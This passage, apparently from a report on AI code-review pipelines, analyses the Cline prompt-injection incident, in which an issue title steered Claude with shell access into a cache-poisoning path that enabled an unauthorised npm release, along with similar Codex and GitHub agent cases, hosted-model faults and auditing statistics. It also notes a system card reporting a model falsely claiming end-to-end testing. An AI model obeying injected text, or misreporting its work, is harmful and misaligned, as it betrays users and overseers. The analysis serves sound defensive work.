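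Amiet's colleague Nathan Hamiel argues in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) that teams who deploy AI coding and review tools increase their attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in. A team deciding whether to add a checker should therefore weigh the faults the checker is likely to catch against the access it needs.

In a broader survey, *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public setups for AI coding agents on GitHub and found six kinds of risky configuration among 409 of them (15.4 per cent). One example is a tool without a fixed version, which can change without any edit to the project. The researchers examined the files but not what happened when the agents ran, so the figure does not show how many of these setups an attacker could exploit.

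## Cline: from an issue-sorting model to an unauthorised release

Cline, a company that makes an open-source AI coding agent, used a language model to sort bug reports from the public. Unlike CodeRabbit's checker, which ran with valuable credentials in reach, the model had no publishing credentials and no permission to change Cline's code. In February 2026 an outsider still published an altered version of Cline's software, using a token they had most likely stolen through the model.

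### From bug report to release

Cline comes as an extension for code editors and as a command-line program, which the company distributes through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. The source code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public message that reports a bug or requests a feature. When someone opens an issue, GitHub can run a workflow, a series of automated steps that the project has defined.

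According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added a workflow in December 2025 that had Anthropic's Claude analyse each new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands. A stranger could therefore write an issue title that Claude would treat as an instruction. Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days. In *Clinejection* (2026), he reports that Claude followed the injected instructions in every test on a copy of the repository.

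| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately |
| 28 January | An outsider opens an issue on Cline's repository containing a prompt injection |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the weakness, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | Khan forwards an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still work |
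| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked them all |
| 17 February | An outsider publishes an altered package, which stays up for about eight hours |

Khan sent three more messages between 8 January and 7 February, but nobody at Cline dealt with the report until it became public. Cline later told Khan that this delay was unacceptable.

The attacker did not get the idea from Khan's article. Using archived GitHub records, Michael Bargury found that the injected issue was opened on 28 January, 12 days before the article appeared. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Bargury suggests that the attacker had come across Khan's public test copy. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's release workflow between 31 January and 3 February. This evidence does not prove that the same person opened the issue and published the package, although Bargury is highly confident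 of it. But Cline had the report for almost four weeks before the first known attack, and removing the workflow took half an hour.

### Why limited permissions did not contain the model

The workflow could read the repository and edit issues. According to Khan, the only secret directly exposed to it was the key used to pay for Claude. A reviewer who checked the workflow's permissions would have found a risk that an attacker could vandalise issues and run up a large bill.

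The issue-sorting workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. GitHub lets workflows save files, such as third-party libraries, in a cache and reuse them in later runs to save time. Cline explains that any workflow in a repository can use the cache, even if it was not written to do so. An attacker who controlled the commands Claude ran could therefore leave altered files in the cache. The nightly workflow would later load those files and run them with access to the publishing credentials.

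A token stolen from the nightly workflow could also publish normal releases, because Cline used the same publisher and npm package for both. Two of the registries for editor extensions tie a token to a publisher, and npm ties it to a package. Cline told Khan that its normal releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule applied only to Cline's own release workflow, and npm accepts a package from anyone with a valid token.

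The full path of authority runs as follows:

```
text written by a stranger
  -> model with shell access
  -> shared cache
  -> nightly release workflow
  -> publishing token
  -> package released under Cline's name
```

An analyst who examined each part alone could have reached a reasonable conclusion every time and still missed the path.

| Part | Likely conclusion from that part alone | What the conclusion leaves out |
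|---|---|---|
| Issue-sorting workflow | A stranger can misuse it but cannot publish | It can write to the release workflow's cache |
| Cache | It returns the files that workflows saved | Strangers can influence one of those workflows |
| Nightly release workflow | It runs on a timer, so strangers cannot start it | Strangers can influence the files it loads |
| Normal release workflow | A maintainer must approve each release | The nightly token can publish without it |
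| npm | It accepts only valid tokens | The holder may be a thief |

The token theft was largely an interaction failure by the test given earlier. The issue-sorting workflow was badly specified, because it let strangers steer a model with shell access, but it could not have published anything on its own. The cache, the nightly workflow and npm all behaved as designed.

A workflow's effective authority is its own permissions plus those of every part it can influence, directly or through other parts. This is a more useful measure than the workflow's permissions alone. Shared storage increases effective authority quickly. If ten workflows all save files to one cache and load files from it, each can influence the other nine, which creates 90 routes of influence. None of these routes appears in any workflow's list of permissions, so an analyst has to find them by listing what each workflow loads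 and who else can change it.

### The token that still worked

After removing the workflow, Cline tried to replace every credential the attacker might have copied. It replaced the tokens for the editor extensions, but for npm, somebody deleted the wrong token. Cline then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the kind that had been exposed.

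The npm page was a second opaque part of the pipeline. It may have been accurate for the tokens it covered, but Cline read an empty list as proof that no token worked, much like the merging program in the earlier example.

Cline also had evidence that the dashboard was wrong. On 10 February somebody claiming to hold valid Cline credentials wrote to Khan, who passed the message on. Cline replied that it had revoked all earlier tokens, and that an audit had matched all 41 npm versions from the period to its source code. The audit was sound, but it could detect a stolen token only if someone had already published with it. Trying the old token would have shown whether it still worked. Six days later the attacker used that token to publish the unauthorised release.

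### What harm the release did

The altered package added one instruction, to install the open-source AI agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. The program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, so most of the eight hours passed after an outside system had detected the problem.

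LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that counts each download as a separate machine. The true number of machines may be lower, because an automated build can download the same package many times.

Cline describes the effect on users as low and maintains that "no malicious code was delivered". *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, from another security company, Endor Labs, also rates the overall impact as low. But Amazon's scanner found that the package did contain malicious code, according to the package's entry in a public malware list, which Corgea's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* reproduces. The blog post quoted by LWN objects that OpenClaw has full access to the system and that nobody had agreed to install it, and Bargury considers the severity as high as it can be.

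Cline and Bargury disagree largely because Cline is judging what this package did, while Bargury is judging what the thief could have done with the same token. Bargury's measure is better for a security analysis of the pipeline, because Cline could not rely on the attacker's restraint. The editor extensions had a far larger audience than the package, with about five million installations by Cline's count. Their tokens may have been exposed for up to 12 days, from the attack on 28 January until their replacement. Cline checked every version published in that time and found no unauthorised ones.

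Cline also states that nobody accessed user data. Its published checks cover releases and source code, so they could not show what OpenClaw did on a user's computer afterwards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* makes the more cautious claim that the company found no evidence of such access.

### Which link each remedy cuts

Cline adopted four of the five remedies below. Khan recommended the other, separate identities for nightly releases, but Cline does not list it among its changes.

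| Remedy | Link it cuts | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the issue-sorting workflow, and give any successor no shell | From a stranger's text to commands | Other workflows that run outsiders' code |
| Use no cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials | From the cache to the release workflow | Other shared files and services |
| Publish nightly versions under a separate package and publisher | From the nightly token to a normal release | Altered nightly versions |
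| Replace stored npm tokens with temporary credentials | From a stolen token to a later release | An attacker inside the release workflow |
| Test that a revoked credential no longer works | From a failed replacement to a release | Credentials nobody knows were stolen |

Removing the cache from the release workflow adds a few minutes to each build, but it protects the credentials even if somebody later adds another badly configured model. It is probably the best trade-off of the five.

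The temporary credentials come from npm's "trusted publishing", in which a project tells npm which GitHub workflow may publish its package. The workflow proves its identity each time and receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent token to steal or forget. Each version also carries a signed record of the workflow run and source code it came from. Endor Labs notes that Cline's maintainers had already set up such a process before the attack, and that the attacker bypassed it with a long-lived token, so the improvement came from making that process the only way to publish.

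Even then, the signed record shows only which workflow produced a package. An attacker who has taken over that workflow can publish a malicious package with a genuine record. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, also describes a weakness in how npm identified trusted projects.

### The same path at TanStack and OpenAI

An attack on TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, showed that temporary credentials are not enough to prevent unauthorised releases. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains that they got into the release workflow through a shared cache and took a credential while the workflow was running, without stealing an npm token beforehand. TanStack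 had tried to confine outsiders' code to a job with read-only permissions, but, as at Cline, that job shared a cache with the release workflow.

The attack involved no language model, because the outsiders could submit code that a workflow would run. It did much more harm than the attack on Cline, since these packages stole credentials from the computers that installed them. The monitoring company Grafana Labs was among the victims. Its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that outside investigators found no evidence of tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

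The closest parallel to Cline is at OpenAI. Its public repository for Codex, the company's coding agent, had a workflow in which Codex read new issues and suggested labels for them. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, describe a path that starts with the text of an issue, leaves the agent's sandbox and passes through a shared cache towards the official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. The credentials they extracted were in the memory of a process that managed the workflow from outside the sandbox, not in the agent's own environment.

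Worty and Madder write that they gained control over publishing the real package. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("Codex's sandbox failed to hold the AI agent"), is more cautious. Worty and Madder ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment, with a looser sandbox setting than OpenAI's public configuration uses, and they did not publish an altered version. The individual steps are therefore well supported, but nobody has shown that the whole chain would have worked against OpenAI's actual setup. There is no sign that anyone infected the official package.

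OpenAI's repair is a good example for other projects. It replaced the agent with a plain request to a language model that has no tools for running commands. Sorting issues requires only a label as output. If the program that receives the answer accepts only labels from a fixed list, a successful prompt injection can do little more than produce a wrong label.

Caches are only one kind of hidden connection. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) describes how an image uploaded to a discussion forum opened a path to an internal repository through OpenAI's login system and a connected Codex account. In *GitLost*, Levi of Noma Security shows that a public issue could make GitHub's own agent reveal the contents of private repositories in the same organisation. The agent could do harm without publishing credentials because it could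 read private material and respond to strangers.

Attackers were also still using an older method that needs no model. On 1 September somebody posted hidden commands in issues, pull requests and comments on 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, explains that the commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code. Investigators found evidence of this in two cases. Developers can fix that mistake completely by passing the text as data, but there is no such fix for prompt injection.

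### GitHub's new defaults

GitHub has since restricted the cache access that Cline's attacker and TanStack's attackers both used. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that a workflow can no longer write to the main branch's shared cache if somebody outside the project can trigger the workflow. This rule would have covered Cline's issue-sorting workflow. The rule applies by default, so it also protects projects whose developers don't know about the problem.

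The rule depends on who can start a workflow, but a workflow may read text written by someone else. Suppose a project schedules a model to summarise the day's new issues every evening. GitHub still lets scheduled workflows write to the cache, so a stranger's issue could reach a model with shell access and a writable cache, as it did at Cline. In September, Gooding (2026) reported in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* that a setting called cache-mode lets a project restrict the cache for a single workflow or job. Someone still has to notice the path from issue to cache and turn the setting on.

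The June rule also still lets untrusted workflows read the cache. Sultan (2026), in *What a GitHub Actions Cache Can Expose to Anyone*, warns that credentials saved there by mistake can leak to people who open pull requests. In common cases, another June change stops GitHub's standard tool for fetching code from loading a stranger's pull request into a workflow with access to secrets. This blocks a route like the one used against TanStack, but it would not have stopped Cline's attacker, who needed only to open an issue.

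GitHub's Agentic Workflows, generally available since November, give an agent read-only access by default and use separate jobs with narrower permissions to make any changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a project grants to the agent directly.

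## A hosted model that changed without notice, and what an audit can establish

A gate can weaken without an attack like those on CodeRabbit and Cline if the company that hosts its model changes the systems that run it. This happened to Anthropic's customers in August and September 2025, when some requests to Claude got worse answers than they would have got in July, although the model's name and weights stayed the same.

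### Three faults under one model name

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in this infrastructure.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August, with a fix on 4 September |
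| Output corruption | An optimisation on Google's chips made unlikely tokens likely | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
| Token selection | A compiler bug could discard the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, late August–4 September; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

Anthropic gives the share of affected requests only for the routing fault. The fault initially affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more to the wrong servers. The share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

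The risk differed greatly between customers. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI. Routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. As a result, some users got bad answers repeatedly while most noticed nothing.

The output corruption could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or an obvious syntax error into code. The token selection fault was harder to notice. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the server picks one at random from the most probable. On Google's chips, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the selection.

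Engineers had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

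Suppose a critic must answer "accept" or "reject" and gives "reject" a probability of 97 per cent. If the server discards the most probable token, the critic will almost certainly answer "accept". The same fault could make a generator write `i <= length` instead of `i < length`, producing code that reads one item past the end of a list but can still pass most tests. The post-mortem doesn't report either error, but both would be harder to notice than a stray Thai word.

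### Why tests and complaints did not locate the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases it to a small group first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In a long answer, the model can correct a bad token a few lines later, but it has no chance to do so when a gate reads only a one-word verdict.

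A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on an average score. If 500 benchmark problems had passed through the faulty router in early August, about four would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all four, its score would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. The benchmarks may not have passed through that router, since one of Anthropic's remedies was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

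Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with a load-balancing change they considered standard. Privacy controls limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the related change there as a precaution.

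Customers learned only later when the faults had occurred. On 9 September, Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted a status notice describing a fault that had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests since 5 August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company closed the incident on 17 September. The post-mortem gives dates and percentages but doesn't identify which of a customer's requests went wrong.

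### Later changes around the model

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse than the rest. A bug in token selection, which affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions, made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Quality also fell each time Codex summarised a long conversation to free up space. To narrow the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and was removing 80 more. A customer would have needed the state of all those switches to know which configuration had reviewed a change.

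In spring 2026 Claude Code got worse again, this time because of changes in the product and not in the servers behind it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made Claude Code delete the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The model went on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course.
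- From 16 to 20 April, the standing instructions told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. In a later test, one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop.

The three changes affected pipelines run through Claude Code but not those that called the model directly through the API. The bug in the second change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use. Anthropic later gave its own review tool the faulty pull requests and the other repositories needed to understand them. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. One bug is too little evidence to estimate either model's miss rate, but the result suggests that a reviewer needs to see the code on both sides of a connection.

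These changes were mistakes or misjudged trade-offs. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a deliberate change that users were not meant to notice. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, and the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", according to the original system card quoted in Willison (2026). The methods included rewriting the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal activity to steer it, and fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days, after protests from researchers. The company told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison,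 2026). Most programming work would never have triggered the safeguard, but a provider can evidently weaken a model's answers on chosen topics without changing the model name that customers select.

### What a change does to a gate tested earlier

When a team measures its critic's miss rate, the result depends on the model, server, settings and standing instructions, so it no longer applies once any of them changes.

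Suppose a critic normally misses 10 per cent of faulty changes and misses 30 per cent on a misconfigured server. If 16 per cent of requests reach such a server, as in the worst hour at Anthropic, the average miss rate rises to 13.2 per cent:

```
0.84 × 10% + 0.16 × 30% = 13.2%
```

The effect is larger if the pipeline reviews each change twice with the same model. If the two reviews err independently on any one server, 1 per cent of flawed changes get past both before the fault. After the fault, if sticky routing sends both reviews to the same server, that share rises to 0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 9%, or about 2.3 per cent. It more than doubles, while the average miss rate goes up by a third. A generator on the same hosted model could also be writing more flaws at the same time.

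Disclosed changes can also defeat a gate if the pipeline ignores the disclosure. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company's apps send such requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 at the time of release, and notify the user. Anthropic's help page confirms that Claude Code also switches models automatically, including for the newer Fable 5.2. Looking for vulnerabilities is a cybersecurity task, so a team that chose Fable as its security critic could get the weaker model's opinion on the changes it wanted Fable to review.

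Unless the customer has asked the API to switch models, it blocks the request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* warns developers that the refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. If a merging program checks only that the call succeeded and that the answer lists no faults, it will merge a change that no model has reviewed. This is the same kind of interaction failure as the unreadable file and the empty list. An attacker might cause it deliberately by adding comments about hacking to a pull request. The classifiers were easy to set off at launch. When the writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a downgrade.

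### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

An auditor with only query access can send inputs and see the outputs. This is enough to measure how often a critic misses planted flaws, how often it rejects sound code, and whether its answers have changed since last month. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and does not depend on how the model works inside. Query access also carries fewer risks than deeper access.

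The same paper says that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. But during Anthropic's faults, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so an audit is faithful only to the servers and settings that answered its queries.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. With access to a model's weights and internal activity, auditors can construct stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Information about training and deployment helps them decide what to test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls queries a minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Whether queries are enough to audit a hosted critic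 depends on the suspected fault.

With logs and configuration, an auditor could have found the routing fault almost at once, without statistics, by counting the short requests that reached servers meant for long ones. OpenAI's team made a similar improvement when it linked each user's complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. But the provider holds most of these records, as was the case for CodeRabbit's customers. They would also have been less useful against the compiler bug, because the chip could return the wrong token even when every setting was as the engineers intended.

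A copy of the weights would not have helped an auditor find any of the three faults. If the auditor had run Sonnet 4 correctly on a separate machine in August 2025, it would have worked normally, because the faults were in the service around the model. Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access is much stronger when an auditor wants to know why a model reached a verdict.

A critic's written explanation cannot settle that question. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, reports that the model's reasoning about being graded is "not always verbalized", and that researchers looked for it in the model's internal activity as well as in its text. The card also describes a case in which the model falsely said it had tested its work end to end. A critic might therefore write that it accepted the download endpoint because the code resolves the full path,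 when it actually did so because of a reassuring comment in the file.

An auditor can test for this with queries alone, by deleting the comment and checking whether the verdict changes. If the verdict changes, the explanation was at best incomplete. If it stays the same, the comment was probably not decisive, but something else the explanation omits may have been. The explanation is still useful as a claim about the code, because a person or a program can check whether the code resolves the path.

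### Detecting a changed model from outside

Research on this problem began by studying dishonest providers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a company that bills for one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. The company might use a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits, or send only some requests to the substitute. It might also recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the real model. If a team sends its critic the same well-known test set every week, a provider could recognise it, so the team should disguise planted flaws as ordinary pull requests.

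*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test that an ordinary user can run. Let θ₀ stand for the model's parameters when monitoring starts and θ₁ for its parameters at the time of the check. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

```
H0: θ0 = θ1   (the model has not changed)
H1: θ0 ≠ θ1   (the model has changed)
```

A good detector raises few false alarms, misses few changes and costs little, since a user who monitors many services has to pay for every token. The definition fits fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of the network) well, but it fits Anthropic's faults badly. Those faults made the answers worse without changing the parameters, so H0 was true throughout August. A detector that compares outputs might still have noticed the decline, but its alarm would formally have counted as false.

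Honest providers also make detection harder because they adjust the randomness of the output, penalties for repetition, and default instructions, often without documenting the changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish such adjustments from partial substitution. An honest adjustment mostly makes a whole batch of responses somewhat more or less typical of the claimed model, while a partial substitution leaves most responses unchanged and adds a few that are very unlikely under that model. The method therefore allows for a general shift and then examines the least likely responses. In tests on real services and artificial mixtures, it detected low rates of substitution with few queries and kept false alarms under control.

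An intermittent fault such as misrouting might leave a similar trace, though the paper is about substitution. Many customers of closed models can't easily measure how unlikely a response is under the claimed model, because they have neither the model nor its token probabilities.

Even reliably detecting a change in a hosted model would not show whether the critic a team uses as its gate had become worse. OpenAI's engineers compared months of the raw tokens sent to their model and found that a software change had added two newline characters around the list of tools. They concluded that this made no difference to performance. To find out whether a critic has begun to miss more flaws, a team has to test it on code with known flaws.

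### How many planted flaws a test needs

Suppose a team plants 300 flaws and the critic catches them all. The 3/*n* rule from the payroll example puts its true miss rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule comes from setting the chance of a perfect score, which is (1 − p)^300 for independent trials with a miss rate of *p*, to 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
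```

At that limit, if the generator writes 1,000 faulty changes a year, ten of them could get through.

The calculation fails if the flaws resemble one another. Suppose the 300 flaws are ten near-copies each of 30 kinds, and the critic catches either all or none of each kind. The test then amounts to 30 trials, and the plausible miss rate rises to about 10 per cent.

Detecting a deterioration takes more flaws than most people would guess. Suppose the critic missed 10 per cent in July and the team wants to know if the rate has risen to 15 per cent. The team accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting alarms in either direction, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise (the test's power). The corresponding points on the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of flaws needed for each version is:

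```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)²
  = 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025
  ≈ 680
```

The number of flaws needed grows quickly as the change gets smaller, roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates. To detect the rise from 10 to 13.2 per cent in the misrouting example, the team would need nearly 1,600 flaws per version. At its original size, the August fault misrouted only 0.8 per cent of requests, which would have moved the same critic's average from 10 to 10.16 per cent. Detecting that change would take more than half a million flaws per version, so no customer could have found the fault this way at that size.

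Running the same flaws through both versions and comparing the verdicts flaw by flaw can reduce the number of flaws needed. In the best case, where the new version misses every flaw the old one missed and some more, about 160 are enough. The reduction is smaller if the critic's verdicts vary from run to run. The team also needs to have saved the old verdicts, because the provider may no longer offer the old configuration.

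The timing of tests matters as much as their size. According to Willison, one set of faults affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A weekly test could miss such a period entirely. More frequent tests bring more false alarms, and even a weekly test at the 5 per cent level will produce two or three a year when nothing is wrong. Each planted flaw should also be sent in a new session, because sticky routing may otherwise send the whole test to one healthy server.

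### What each record proves

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned model version | Which weights the provider undertakes to use | Routing, safety classifiers and token selection |
| Recorded inputs and outputs | What the pipeline sent and what came back | Which server and settings produced the answer |
| Signed build record | Which workflow made a release, from which source code | Whether the code is sound |
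| Repeated tests with planted flaws | The approximate miss rate on those flaws at those times | Other kinds of flaw, and faults between tests |

Pinning means requesting an exact model version instead of an alias, a short name that the provider can point at a newer model. An alias can also select different models on different platforms. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the Opus alias selects Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's platform and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's, and older versions of the tool resolve aliases differently again. Pinning removes this uncertainty, but the service around the model can still change. An earlier edition of Anthropic's model documentation described dated versions as identical across platforms and unchanging. The current edition guarantees only that the weights stay fixed, and lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among the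 parts that can change.

Pinning has drawbacks too. A team that had stayed with Opus 4.6 would have kept a reviewer that missed the Claude Code bug. Providers also retire old versions, so every pinned gate must eventually move to a new model and be measured again.

Recorded inputs and outputs let an investigator see exactly what a critic received, including any injected text, and what it answered. They don't prove that the named model produced the answer, because the provider supplies that name. Replaying the input doesn't prove it either, because models choose tokens partly at random and a different answer may be due to chance rather than a change in the system.

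A signed build record, such as those npm's trusted publishing produces, also contains a digital fingerprint of the finished file, which reveals any later alteration. A team could add fingerprints of every critic's input and output, which would tie each verdict to an exact version of the change and prevent anyone from substituting a better review after an incident. But a signature doesn't show that an approval was correct, because the workflow signs records of mistaken approvals too.

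All four kinds of evidence could have been in order on 31 August 2025 while up to one in six requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. None of it proves that a particular change is free of flaws, or that the next request will be handled the same way as the last.

Records are more useful once a provider admits a fault. A team with complete records could have found every change that Sonnet 4 had approved since 5 August, rechecked those changes with a working critic, and traced any new flaw to the releases that contained it. A team that had kept only the verdicts could not have told which model gave each approval or which version of the code it covered.
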